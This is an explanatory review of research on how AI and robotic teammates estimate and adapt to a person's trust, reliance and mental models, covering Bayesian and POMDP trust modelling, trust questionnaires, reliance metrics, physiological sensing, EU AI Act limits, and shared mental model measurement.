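# How AI teammates model a person's trust, skill and understanding, and adapt to them

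## What it means for an AI teammate to model its partner

An AI system that works alongside a person can keep a running estimate, called a user model, of how much the person trusts it, what they do well, and what they believe about the job and the system. The system can then act on this model, for instance by explaining more, by taking over a task or leaving it alone, or by doing easy things before hard ones. The subject grew out of robotics and human factors (the study of people at work with machines), and now extends to software agents that run on language models and store information about their users.

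*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot arm clearing a table that holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm can lift all of them safely, but newcomers don't know this, and they stop the arm when it reaches for the glass because they fear the glass will fall and break. The paper also simulates a variant in which the arm would drop the glass nine times out of ten. In that case the cautious newcomer is right to stop the arm, and the problem is a more trusting user who lets it go ahead.

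So the robot's best next move depends partly on the person's trust. The robot can't observe trust directly, but it can observe whether the person reaches in or stays put. Its software can therefore run a loop in which it observes what the person does, revises its estimate of their trust, picks an action based on that estimate, and observes again. Every action also gives the person new evidence about the robot, so clearing a bottle changes the trust that the software is trying to estimate. The same loop can track a person's skill or beliefs, which the robot's actions can also change.

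### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Letting a robot handle a sealed water bottle takes hardly any trust, because nothing bad happens if the robot drops it.

Reliance means accepting the machine's advice or letting it act. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because workload, self-confidence and other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on. This complicates the loop, because the robot observes reliance and has to infer trust from it. Someone who lets the arm take the glass may trust it, or may not have been looking.

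Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, or accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to under-reliance, or rejecting the machine's output when it is right, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them. A designer who aims for calibration will sometimes want a user to trust the system less.

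Calibration can also depend on what Lee and See call "specificity", the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a machine rather than the machine as a whole. A user with specific trust might let the robot handle the bottles but handle the glass themselves. Chen and colleagues represent trust in the entire robot as a single number, which they name as a limitation of their model.

*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, recommends that studies state whose trust they measure and in whom: a person's trust in the AI, in a human colleague, in the mixed team, or in the organisation that runs the system. From here on, "trust" on its own means the person's trust in the AI.

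These ideas predate modern AI. Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might govern people's relations with automation much as it governs their relations with each other. Lee and See trace the idea of calibration to Muir's 1987 work, and laboratory studies by Muir and by Lee and Moray followed over the next few years. The operators in these studies had to decide when to leave a process to an automatic controller.

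### Mental models, and who has a model of what

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain it and predict what it will do. These pictures are simplified and often partly wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) repeats an example from the psychologist Donald Norman, in which people press the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than they need to, a habit that works even though it is based on an inaccurate picture of the calculator.

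Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended the idea to teams in 1993 to study how human crews train. They proposed that each member carries up to four models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates (their habits, beliefs and personalities) and how the team interacts (who does what and who talks to whom). When these models are similar enough across members for each to predict the others, the team has a shared mental model. Members can then anticipate what a colleague needs without asking, and studies of human crews link such similarity to better performance.

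Applying this to a person and an AI takes some care, because three things can go by the same name: the human's model of the AI ("that gripper will slip on thin glass"), the AI's model of the human ("this user probably has low trust"), and their agreement about the task. In the online version of the table-clearing task, Chen and colleagues told participants beforehand how many points each object was worth and the penalty for breaking one, so the person and the robot had the same definition of success. The problem was in the human's model of the AI, and a better understanding of the task would not have helped.

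Andrews and colleagues criticise some earlier robotics researchers for describing a shared mental model as something a single robot has. Those researchers had built a detailed model of the human into the robot but had never compared it with what the human actually thought. A mental model can only be shared between two parties, and a robot's model of its user can be detailed but false. Even when a person and a robot agree, both may be wrong, as when both expect the arm to manage the glass and it can't.

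### Why the estimate has to be about one person

People react quite differently to similar experience, which is a problem for a designer who skips the user model and builds for the average user. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people carry out a simulated surveillance task over 100 ten-second trials. Participants kept a drifting circle centred on one display and looked for a human figure in drone photographs on another, and they could see only one display at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial, and was right between 62% and 70% of the time, depending on the group. After every trial, participants learned whether the detector had been correct and rated their trust in it on a sliding scale.

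A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into three types. Ninety-one were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the detector's track record and settled as they gained experience. Twenty-five were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low. The other 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. An average over all 130 would look roughly like the first group and would mislead a designer about the other 39 people. Disbelievers were also the least likely to follow the detector without checking the photographs themselves.

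Earlier studies had found the same three types. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, identified them when they noticed that their model predicted most participants' trust well but was badly wrong for some. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found them again where the robot made a series of linked recommendations. However, these studies come from one research group, and others have grouped people differently. Chung and Yang cite McMahon and colleagues, who found two types, "followers" and "preservers", and Liu and colleagues, who found a "confident" and a "skeptical" group. The finding that people differ this much seems safer than any particular set of types, which are probably best treated as convenient summaries.

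Chung and Yang tried to predict a person's type in advance from a questionnaire on seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism, extraversion and how well the person expected the technology to perform. Their decision tree was right 70% of the time, but so was a rule that labelled all 130 participants Bayesian decision makers, so overall accuracy is little evidence here of whether the questionnaire helps. General attitudes can even be misleading. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures than low scorers did, 53.4% against 18.7%, when its reliability was constant. These findings favour observing what a person does over relying on a questionnaire.

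### Estimating something nobody can see

Trust is a latent variable, which means it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from things that can. The usual method is Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability for each possibility and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in.

Take the simplest possible user model, in which a person's trust is either high or low and the software starts with even odds. Suppose that 90% of high-trust people let the arm take the can of fish, and that only 30% of low-trust people do. (These percentages are invented for the example.) The person lets the arm proceed. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

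P(high trust, given that the person let it proceed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the person had stepped in, the same calculation would have given (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 0.125. The 0.75 is the probability the software assigns to the person's trust being high, not a measure of how much the person trusts the robot.

How much the software learns about a person depends on which object the robot arm reaches for. In Chen and colleagues' scoring, the pair earns 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. Dropping a bottle loses no points, dropping the can loses 4 and breaking the glass loses 9. If the person takes over, the score for that object is zero. Someone who thinks the robot will succeed with probability *p* expects 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from letting it take the glass, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.75.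 For the can, the threshold is two-thirds. Because the pair can't lose points on a bottle, nearly everyone lets the robot take it, and the software learns almost nothing about them. A newcomer who gives the robot a 70% chance with the glass is being sensible when they stop it.

Updating gives the software an estimate. To decide what to do with it, Chen and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a method for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The planner needs to know:

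- what the situation could be (here, which objects remain and how high the person's trust is)
- what the robot can do
- how each action is likely to change the situation, including the hidden part
- what the robot will observe afterwards
- how many points each outcome earns

The planner then searches for the rule that earns the most points over the whole task, given the current probabilities for whatever it cannot observe.

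To continue the example, suppose that high-trust people let the arm take the glass 80% of the time and low-trust people 20% of the time, and that seeing the arm move a bottle safely turns 40% of low-trust people into high-trust ones. Only one bottle and the glass remain, and the arm never drops anything. If the arm reaches for the glass first, the chance that the person allows it is 0.5, which is worth 1.5 points on average. The bottle adds 1 more, for an expected total of 2.5. If the arm starts with the bottle, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance that the person lets it take the glass rises to 0.62. The expected total is then 1 + 1.86, or 2.86. A planner that looked only one move ahead would choose the glass first, because 1.5 is more than 1.

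If the arm instead drops the glass nine times in ten, the pair loses 7.8 points on average each time the person allows the attempt. The bottle-first plan builds trust, which makes the person more likely to allow the attempt. The same calculation that favoured building trust now counts against it, because the planner maximises points and trust affects its choice only by changing what the person will do.

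A Markov model makes the strong assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Chen and colleagues use the trust level to stand in for the entire history of the interaction, because planning over all possible histories would be extremely difficult. This is an approximation, and their own data don't fit it perfectly. Early successes raised people's trust more than later ones did, which a rule based only on the current trust level and the latest outcome cannot directly represent.

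### Teammate or tool

Whether any of this makes the AI a teammate is disputed. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should drop the word "teammate". They may not be able to deliver a perfect teammate, appealing as that sounds, and users may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed." He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves human goals and people stay in control.

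*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, grants that these arguments have merit but keeps the word. To belong to a team, the report says, an AI system must do work that depends on the work of others, and theirs must depend on it. It also needs some autonomy in doing that work. A map doesn't qualify because, although a soldier depends heavily on it, it does not adjust to what the soldier does. The report adds that a team member need not be human, since soldiers have long worked with animals. It also rejects the idea that calling a person and an AI a team makes them equal in ability, responsibility or authority. That seems to answer part of Shneiderman's worry, though not the part about what users will expect when they hear the word.

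Researchers use the term human-AI team loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) read 252 papers that used the term and excluded 111 that used it only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, and gave no further information about the set-up. The 53 experimental papers that passed all the screening fell into five different kinds of team. In one, a person and an AI checked faces at the door of a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI flew reconnaissance missions to take photographs. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer readily between such cases, and they criticize existing definitions for not explaining how to tell an AI teammate from a tool.

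Researchers are still debating whether AI should be more like a tool or a teammate. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how the labels affect people's acceptance of AI, begins by observing that use of the word "teammate" has outpaced evidence about its effects.

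In November 2026, ten researchers presented a paper at the BritCHI conference in London that helps clarify this. It separates what an AI system does, how people experience it, and what responsibilities it should have, according to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the German research centre where two of the ten work. An assistant may do a colleague's work, and people may treat it as a colleague, even if it cannot take on a colleague's legal or ethical responsibilities. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but its distinctions are useful here. The table-clearing robot functions as a teammate, because its best move depends on the person's move, and vice versa. How people experience the robot can only be learned by studying them, and it bears directly on their trust. Neither what the robot does nor how people experience it settles whether software should be allowed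 to raise or lower a person's trust on purpose, or who is accountable when it does.

In functional terms, a human-AI team is at least one person and one AI system whose work depends on each other's and serves a common goal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) drew a similar line in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of the experimental literature that excluded studies of people who merely used an AI-supported tool. They kept 133 papers from an initial search that returned about 6,000, and found that many of the remaining studies still neglect how a team adapts as its work goes on.

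## Measuring how much a person trusts an AI

To build software that estimates trust from people's behavior, designers need examples of people whose trust they already know. Researchers get these by asking people, observing what they do with an AI's advice, or recording signals from their bodies. Asking is by far the most common method. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

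### Questionnaires

For the table-clearing robot, Chen and colleagues measured trust with four questions written by Muir. Participants rated how well they could predict the robot's behaviour, how much they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations later, and how much they trusted it overall. The trust score was the average of the four answers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

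Averaging the answers loses some information. A person who answers 7, 6, 3 and 4 gets the same score of 5 as someone who answers 5 every time, although the first person finds the robot predictable and doubts that it will cope in future. The score is also noisy. Chen and colleagues' model treats each score as the person's real trust plus a random error, so a score of 5 is evidence that trust is near 5.

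The most widely used questionnaire is longer. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) proposed its 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable".

The team wanted to build the scale from data instead of from a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped select 96 words connected with trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and 30 more people rated the similarity of pairs drawn from 30 of the words. A clustering method then sorted the words into groups, and the team wrote a statement for each group. "Beware" became "I am wary of the system". A group that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love"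 became "The system is reliable", although that statement seems far in meaning from those words.

The people who rated the words were thinking about automated systems in general, not one they had just used. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said it still needed validation. They suggested testing it by making a system worse and checking that people's ratings and use of the system fell together. Other researchers widely adopted the scale anyway.

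### One score or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. The closer one group of people rated a word to trust, the further another group tended to rate it from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95 (−1 would be perfect opposition). Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust answers, so that 1 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 1, and average all 12 answers. But that correlation was between average ratings of words, so we can't infer from it whether one person can both trust and distrust the same machine.

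Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and the AI performed badly in one of the two. In the bad versions, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. Scores on the scale easily distinguished good performance from bad. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't.

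However, a single trust score fitted the pattern of answers poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but still allows for some people scoring high on both or low on both. The two-score version's error was still above the paper's target on one index, at 0.103 when the target was below 0.06.

The split into two scores may instead come from how the statements are worded. All the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them differently, which can create a second factor from wording alone. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think that theory favours two scores. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found the same two groups of statements and raised the same doubt about wording, but still judged the scale fit to measure trust in AI, with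 all 12 answers averaged into one score.

The choice matters for a model of one person. Suppose a newcomer with few opinions averages 2 on the seven trust statements and 1.2 on the five distrust statements. An experienced user, who has seen the AI do some jobs brilliantly and others terribly, averages 6 and 6.8. Reversing the distrust answers turns the newcomer's 1.2 into 6.8 and the experienced user's 6.8 into 1.2, so the single scores are:

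- newcomer: (7 × 2 + 5 × 6.8) / 12 = 4
- experienced user: (7 × 6 + 5 × 1.2) / 12 = 4

An AI teammate should probably treat these two people very differently. Reporting two scores takes no extra work and distinguishes the two people, whichever explanation of the statistics is right.

The original scale is also skewed towards positive ratings, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*. So a score slightly above the midpoint is weak evidence that somebody trusts a system. Comparing scores between two systems, or between two moments, is safer.

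### What a questionnaire is about, and when people answer it

Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 statements covering six topics: how reliable and competent the system is, how predictable and understandable it is, how familiar the person is with similar systems, what they think of the developers' intentions, how inclined they are to trust automation generally, and how much they trust this system. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers then reverse the scores for negative statements and average each topic separately.

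Some of these answers can hardly change during a task. For example, a person who agrees beforehand that "I have already used similar systems" will still agree afterward. The questionnaire therefore seems most useful at the start, to separate what people bring to the task from what they learn during it.

The HRI Scale Database, where experts check questionnaires against a list of guidelines, rates Körber's questionnaire at 62% in its entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). The reviewers credit Körber with testing its reliability and validity. They also note that he did not run a second test of how the statements group together, that he added two statements after the analysis, and that the final statements do not capture trust as he defined it, which rests on a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does.

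A questionnaire also has to make clear who or what is being rated. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions had help from an AI. Participants rated their trust in the adviser, the AI and the pair separately. When the adviser made a mistake, trust in the adviser fell, but trust in the AI did not rise even when people saw it correct the mistake. A single question about "the system" would have combined these separate ratings into one.

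Researchers usually give the 12-item scale once, at the end of a task or block, because answering it interrupts the work and may influence how people later use the AI. But a single final rating can't show how trust changed along the way. It would have measured each of Chung and Yang's "oscillators" at an arbitrary point in the swing, and some would have looked just like people whose trust had been steady throughout. Giving all 12 statements after each of that experiment's 100 trials would have required 1,200 answers per person.

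*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a compromise by cutting the scale to three statements: that the person is confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two studies, 182 and 180 people read descriptions of a better or worse assistant, and the short version distinguished between the assistants much as the full scale did. It also detected differences in the assistant's integrity, although none of the three statements mentions integrity.

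Some researchers measure trust with only one question. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems, which is quick enough to track changes in trust. However, Scharowski and colleagues warn that single questions are generally less suitable for measuring complex attitudes, and that measures researchers devise themselves make studies hard to compare.

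### Reliance as a measure

In principle, behaviour can be recorded without asking the person anything extra. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, a person first answered a problem alone, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The measures use only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because when the two agree, it is hard to tell from the final answer whether the AI had any influence.

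Suppose that a person and an AI disagree 20 times, with these results:

| | Person switched to the AI's answer | Person did not switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| AI was wrong | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All disagreements | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The switch rate is the share of all disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. Under-reliance is the share of cases with a correct AI in which the person did not switch. Over-reliance is the share of cases with a wrong AI in which the person did:

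- switch rate = 13 / 20 = 65%
- under-reliance = 3 / 12 = 25%
- over-reliance = 4 / 8 = 50%

The switch rate alone is a poor measure of judgement. Somebody who switched in all 12 cases where the AI was right and in one where it was wrong would also have a switch rate of 65%, but their under-reliance would be 0% and their over-reliance only 12.5%. The switch rate also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right in 16 of the 20 disagreements, the person in the table, with the same rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, would have switched 14 times, a switch rate of 70%.

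These measures need more data than they seem to. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's tasks, people chose between two answers to each of 30 school science questions. They got 67% right on their own, and one version of the simulated AI got 71% right. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 13 questions, and the AI would be wrong on about six of those. Each person's over-reliance score would be based on about six decisions, so one different choice would move it by about 17 percentage points. That is tolerable when researchers average over a group, but it is a serious problem for software that has to assess a single user.

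Reliance is harder to measure outside the laboratory. Researchers can compute over-reliance and under-reliance only once they know the right answer, which may take months in medicine and may never happen in planning. People at work also don't usually write down their own answer before they look at the AI's, so when they accept its advice, researchers can't tell whether it changed their minds or they would have done the same thing anyway.

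### Why reliance is not trust

Even a perfect record of when a person relies on an AI would not measure their trust in it, because reliance also depends on how confident they are in their own answers. Suppose two people both think an AI is right 70% of the time, but one thinks their own answers are right 60% of the time and the other thinks 85%. If each wants the best chance of a correct answer, the first will switch to the AI's answer when it disagrees with theirs, and the second won't.

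Risk has a similar effect. In the table-clearing task, someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with any object should let it take the can but stop it at the glass. An observer who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the person's trust had collapsed. Workload matters too. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept a suggested diagnosis for lack of time to check it, but check the same suggestion carefully on a quiet afternoon.

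Theorists disagree about whether these influences are separate from trust. Lee and See keep workload and self-confidence separate from it. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, describe a later model by Hoff and Bashir in which workload, risk, self-confidence and mood help to form "situational trust", which is specific to the moment. On that view, the doctor's trust itself might change on a busy day. Both accounts can predict the same behaviour, so a researcher trying to decide between them would have to ask the doctor as well as observe what the doctor does.

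### Signals from the body

Sensors could measure trust continuously without interrupting the person. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly, which happens under stress or excitement. Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. Software extracts features from these recordings, such as the strength of a particular brain rhythm, and uses them to estimate either a category ("trusts" or "distrusts") or a level of trust.

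Akash and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines Using EEG and GSR*, used brain activity and skin conductance from 45 people to classify whether they trusted a machine. Participants imagined driving a car with a sensor that reported obstacles, and chose whether to trust each report. Classifiers that used the same set of features for everyone distinguished trust from distrust with an average accuracy of about 71%, and choosing the features separately for each person raised this to about 79%. Each participant had their own classifier, trained on that person's data, so these figures don't measure how well the method would work on a new person without a training session first.

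Eye movements can show how often a person checks on the automation, which is closer to trust than sweating is. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) put 35 people in a driving simulator with a highly automated car and gave them a visually demanding task to do during the drive. Those who reported more trust tended to check on the automation less often, and people whose trust rose during the session checked less as it went on. The study reported a correlation and did not test a classifier, so there is no figure for how accurately eye movements would predict a new driver's trust.

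The main weakness of body signals is that they are not specific to trust. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for emergency teams that would use brain, heart and eye signals to estimate workload, stress and emotion, and then estimate trust from those. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no test of it. By its reasoning, a jump in arousal just after the AI acts may mean that the person is confused or concerned. But people in an emergency have many other reasons to be alarmed, such as a fire, and a sensor can't easily distinguish that alarm from distrust of the AI.

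### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act may restrict how employers use such sensors. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The European Commission published guidelines on it in the same month. The Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, including facial expressions, voice and typing patterns, but not from the meaning of what a person writes. It also interprets the exceptions narrowly. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer can't use it to justify general monitoring of stress.

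Whether trust counts as an emotion is less clear. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and satisfaction, but not trust, and the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that inferred directly from eye movements that a person rarely checks the automation might therefore be lawful. Fernando and colleagues' design would be harder to defend in an ordinary office, because it uses estimates of emotion to estimate trust. A fire service might argue that the same design protects lives, but it would need to show that the actual purpose was safety and not just better teamwork. A log of which suggestions an employee accepted seems to fall outside this ban because it contains no biometric data, but data protection law still applies.

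### How well the measures agree

Body signals are hard to use as an independent check on the other measures. A classifier that infers trust from them has to learn from examples labelled "trust" or "distrust", and those labels come from people's answers, their choices or the researcher's assumptions about how they felt. Any errors in the labels carry over to the classifier.

Hergeth and colleagues found some evidence, in a study of drivers, that questionnaires and eye movements agree as measures of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason found that questionnaire answers were also related to reliance. People who reported more trust after one problem were more likely to switch to the AI's answer on the next, but records of the interactions were not enough to identify when reported trust was very high or very low.

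*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports a stronger relationship, though one to treat with more caution. In its first two studies, with 270 people each, trust scores and a few other variables together explained over 70% of the variation in people's intention to use an AI. But participants had only read about the AI, and they answered the questions about trust and intention in the same sitting. Someone who has just agreed that they can trust a system is unlikely to then say they would ignore its recommendation. The paper notes that people don't always act on their intentions, and calls for tests against actual behaviour.

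None of these studies collected questionnaires, reliance and body signals from the same people, so they don't show how well all three agree. Comparisons of two measures at a time suggest that they overlap but aren't interchangeable. Disagreement between them can also be useful, because it can point to something other than trust. For example, a person who reports low trust but accepts nearly everything the AI suggests may be overworked or unsure of themselves, and trying to win their trust wouldn't address either cause.

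### Do the old scales suit language models?

Jian and colleagues wrote their statements with aircraft and control rooms in mind. Several research groups now argue that language models need new scales because they hold conversations. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that older measures focus on whether a system works and neglect the social and emotional side of trust. They surveyed people in China and the United States, using 1,546 responses to find the structure of their scale and 1,426 to confirm it. The scale has four parts: emotional trust, trust in the AI's competence, belief in its benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk.

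De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and kept six statements in two groups, which they call "closeness" and "reliance". Reliance here is self-reported, not observed behaviour. The two groups had a correlation of 0.77 in the first analysis, and some statistics pointed to a single factor, but De Duro and colleagues chose two, partly because theory suggested it. One of the six statements is that the person trusts the model's results overall but always has the last word. Agreement counts as trust, though a careful user who checks everything could equally agree.

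People seem to judge an AI's competence separately from its intentions, but they don't seem to distinguish its kindness from its honesty. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale designed around benevolence, integrity and competence. Answers about benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.966 after correcting for measurement error, so the study merged them. Sun and colleagues' scale also combines these two.

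The old scales may still be useful. The 12-item scale distinguished good chatbots from bad ones in Scharowski and colleagues' videos, and good virtual assistants from bad ones in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. The new scales may capture something extra, but the neat grouping of their statements is no evidence that they predict reliance any better. Testing that would require a study in which people answered both kinds of scale and then worked with the same AI.

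General scales that ask about trust in "the AI" also can't capture that a person may trust one model for some jobs and not for others. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who has learned that a chatbot writes good poems but invents scientific references. This person shows calibrated trust by using it for poems and double-checking every reference. One remedy is to design a scale for a single use. Kopka and colleagues (2025) did this for AI-generated health advice, with a questionnaire that measures trust and distrust separately and has a four-item short form. An agent that can send emails, edit files and spend money would need a similar scale for each kind of action, because a person who is happy to let it draft an email may have good reason not to let it send one.

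## Measuring whether human and AI understand the task and each other alike

One person may stop the table-clearing robot at the wine glass because they think the gripper will slip. Another may trust the gripper fully but not realise that the robot is meant to clear the glass. These two people need different help, but a low rate of reliance doesn't distinguish them. Researchers have to find out what each person believes about the robot and the task, and compare those beliefs with what the robot does. Most of the methods for doing this come from research on human crews.

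### Comparing two people's mental models

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean capturing someone's mental model in a form that others can examine. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, the most common methods have participants show how they think concepts are related. Participants may rate how closely each pair is related, draw a map with lines between related concepts, or sort concept cards into piles.

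Measuring a person's mental model gives researchers their own model of it, which can be wrong. Researchers learn only about the concepts they thought to include. Their questions can also change the answers, since someone asked how far an AI can be trusted may become warier of it.

Suppose two firefighters and their instructor each rate all 10 pairs of five concepts (window, smoke, flames, hose and radio) from 1 to 7. For each person, a researcher draws a link between any two concepts rated 5 or higher.

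| Pair | Firefighter A | Firefighter B | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| window and smoke | link | link | link |
| smoke and flames | link | link | link |
| flames and hose | link | link | link |
| hose and radio | link | | link |
| window and radio | | link | |
| smoke and hose | | link | |
| window and flames | | | link |
| the other three pairs | | | |

One way to score similarity is to divide the number of links that both firefighters drew by the number that at least one of them drew:

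similarity = 3 / 6 = 0.5

Another way is to count every pair on which they agree, including the four that neither of them linked. That gives 7 / 10, or 0.7, but two people who drew four and five links at random would agree on half the pairs on average. Because the score depends on the counting method, results from different studies are hard to compare unless the researchers counted in the same way. Some methods avoid a fixed cut-off like the 5 used here. The Pathfinder algorithm, for example, keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of closer links connects them.

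### Agreeing and being wrong

Accuracy uses the same calculation but compares each person's links with a correct standard, here the instructor's. Firefighter A and the instructor drew five distinct links in total and have four in common, so A scores 4 / 5, or 0.8. Firefighter B scores 3 / 7, or 0.43.

Neither firefighter linked the window with the flames. They agree, but both are wrong, because opening a window can feed a fire with air. Firefighter A still scores 0.8 because the calculation treats every link as equally important. A researcher who cares about safety might give more weight to links that would be dangerous to miss.

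Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a shared mental model should include accuracy. According to the review, Jonker and colleagues define sharing purely as giving the same answers. In their meta-analysis of how to measure shared mental models, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) included only studies that compared teammates with each other. Agreement is enough for a convention, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, but not for how an aircraft handles, which doesn't depend on what the crew thinks. Accuracy is hard to measure, though, because nobody may know the ideal model of a complicated task. Researchers then use an expert's model, which may be wrong.

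Specialists don't need identical knowledge either. To measure what teams know, Nancy Cooke proposed testing members separately on their own role and on their colleagues' roles. She found that teams learned more about each other's roles over time, and that this was associated with better performance. Other researchers ask members how similar they think their understanding is. The answers also correlate with performance, but this is a different measure, because two people can think they agree when they don't.

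Accuracy matters more when one team member is an AI. Two people can adjust to each other, but much of an AI system's behaviour may be fixed, such as when it takes its turn or which commands it accepts. The person has to learn the correct expectations for those parts.

### What the studies of human teams found

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator on a personal computer. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts, and a network algorithm scored how similar the two students' mental models were, once for the task and once for the team. Greater similarity of either kind went with better teamwork and performance afterwards. They also found that teamwork accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance, so similar models seemed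 to help pairs perform better only by helping them work together.

Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 military combat teams and also found that teams with more similar models performed better, as did teams with more accurate models. However, the review mentions another study in which accuracy had only a marginal effect.

The broadest evidence comes from *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), which combined 231 correlations from 65 independent studies. It found strong positive relationships between team cognition and how well members worked together. Team cognition is broader than a shared mental model because it also includes knowing which colleague knows what.

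Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) extended *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* with newer studies and confirmed its general result. In the original data, how knowledge was spread across a team was more closely related to both teamwork and performance than how similar members' knowledge was. In the larger set, however, similarity was more closely related to performance. Both kinds of team cognition matter for a person and an AI, who usually know very different things.

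The relationship seemed secure enough for *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) to examine when it is stronger or weaker. However, most of this evidence is correlational, and the influence probably runs both ways. People who think alike communicate more easily, and good communication makes people think more alike.

### When one member is an AI

An AI's knowledge of a task may consist of logical rules, a plan, a policy (which gives an action for each situation) or the weights of a neural network. Rules and plans are fairly easy to compare with a person's concept map, and some robot architectures store an explicit model of goals and roles that a researcher can read. It is much harder to tell from a neural network's weights whether, for example, the network associates open windows with bigger fires.

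A language model can fill in a questionnaire, which most of the systems in the 2022 review could not. But its answers are just another kind of output, and it may not act on them during a task, so researchers still have to check them against its behaviour.

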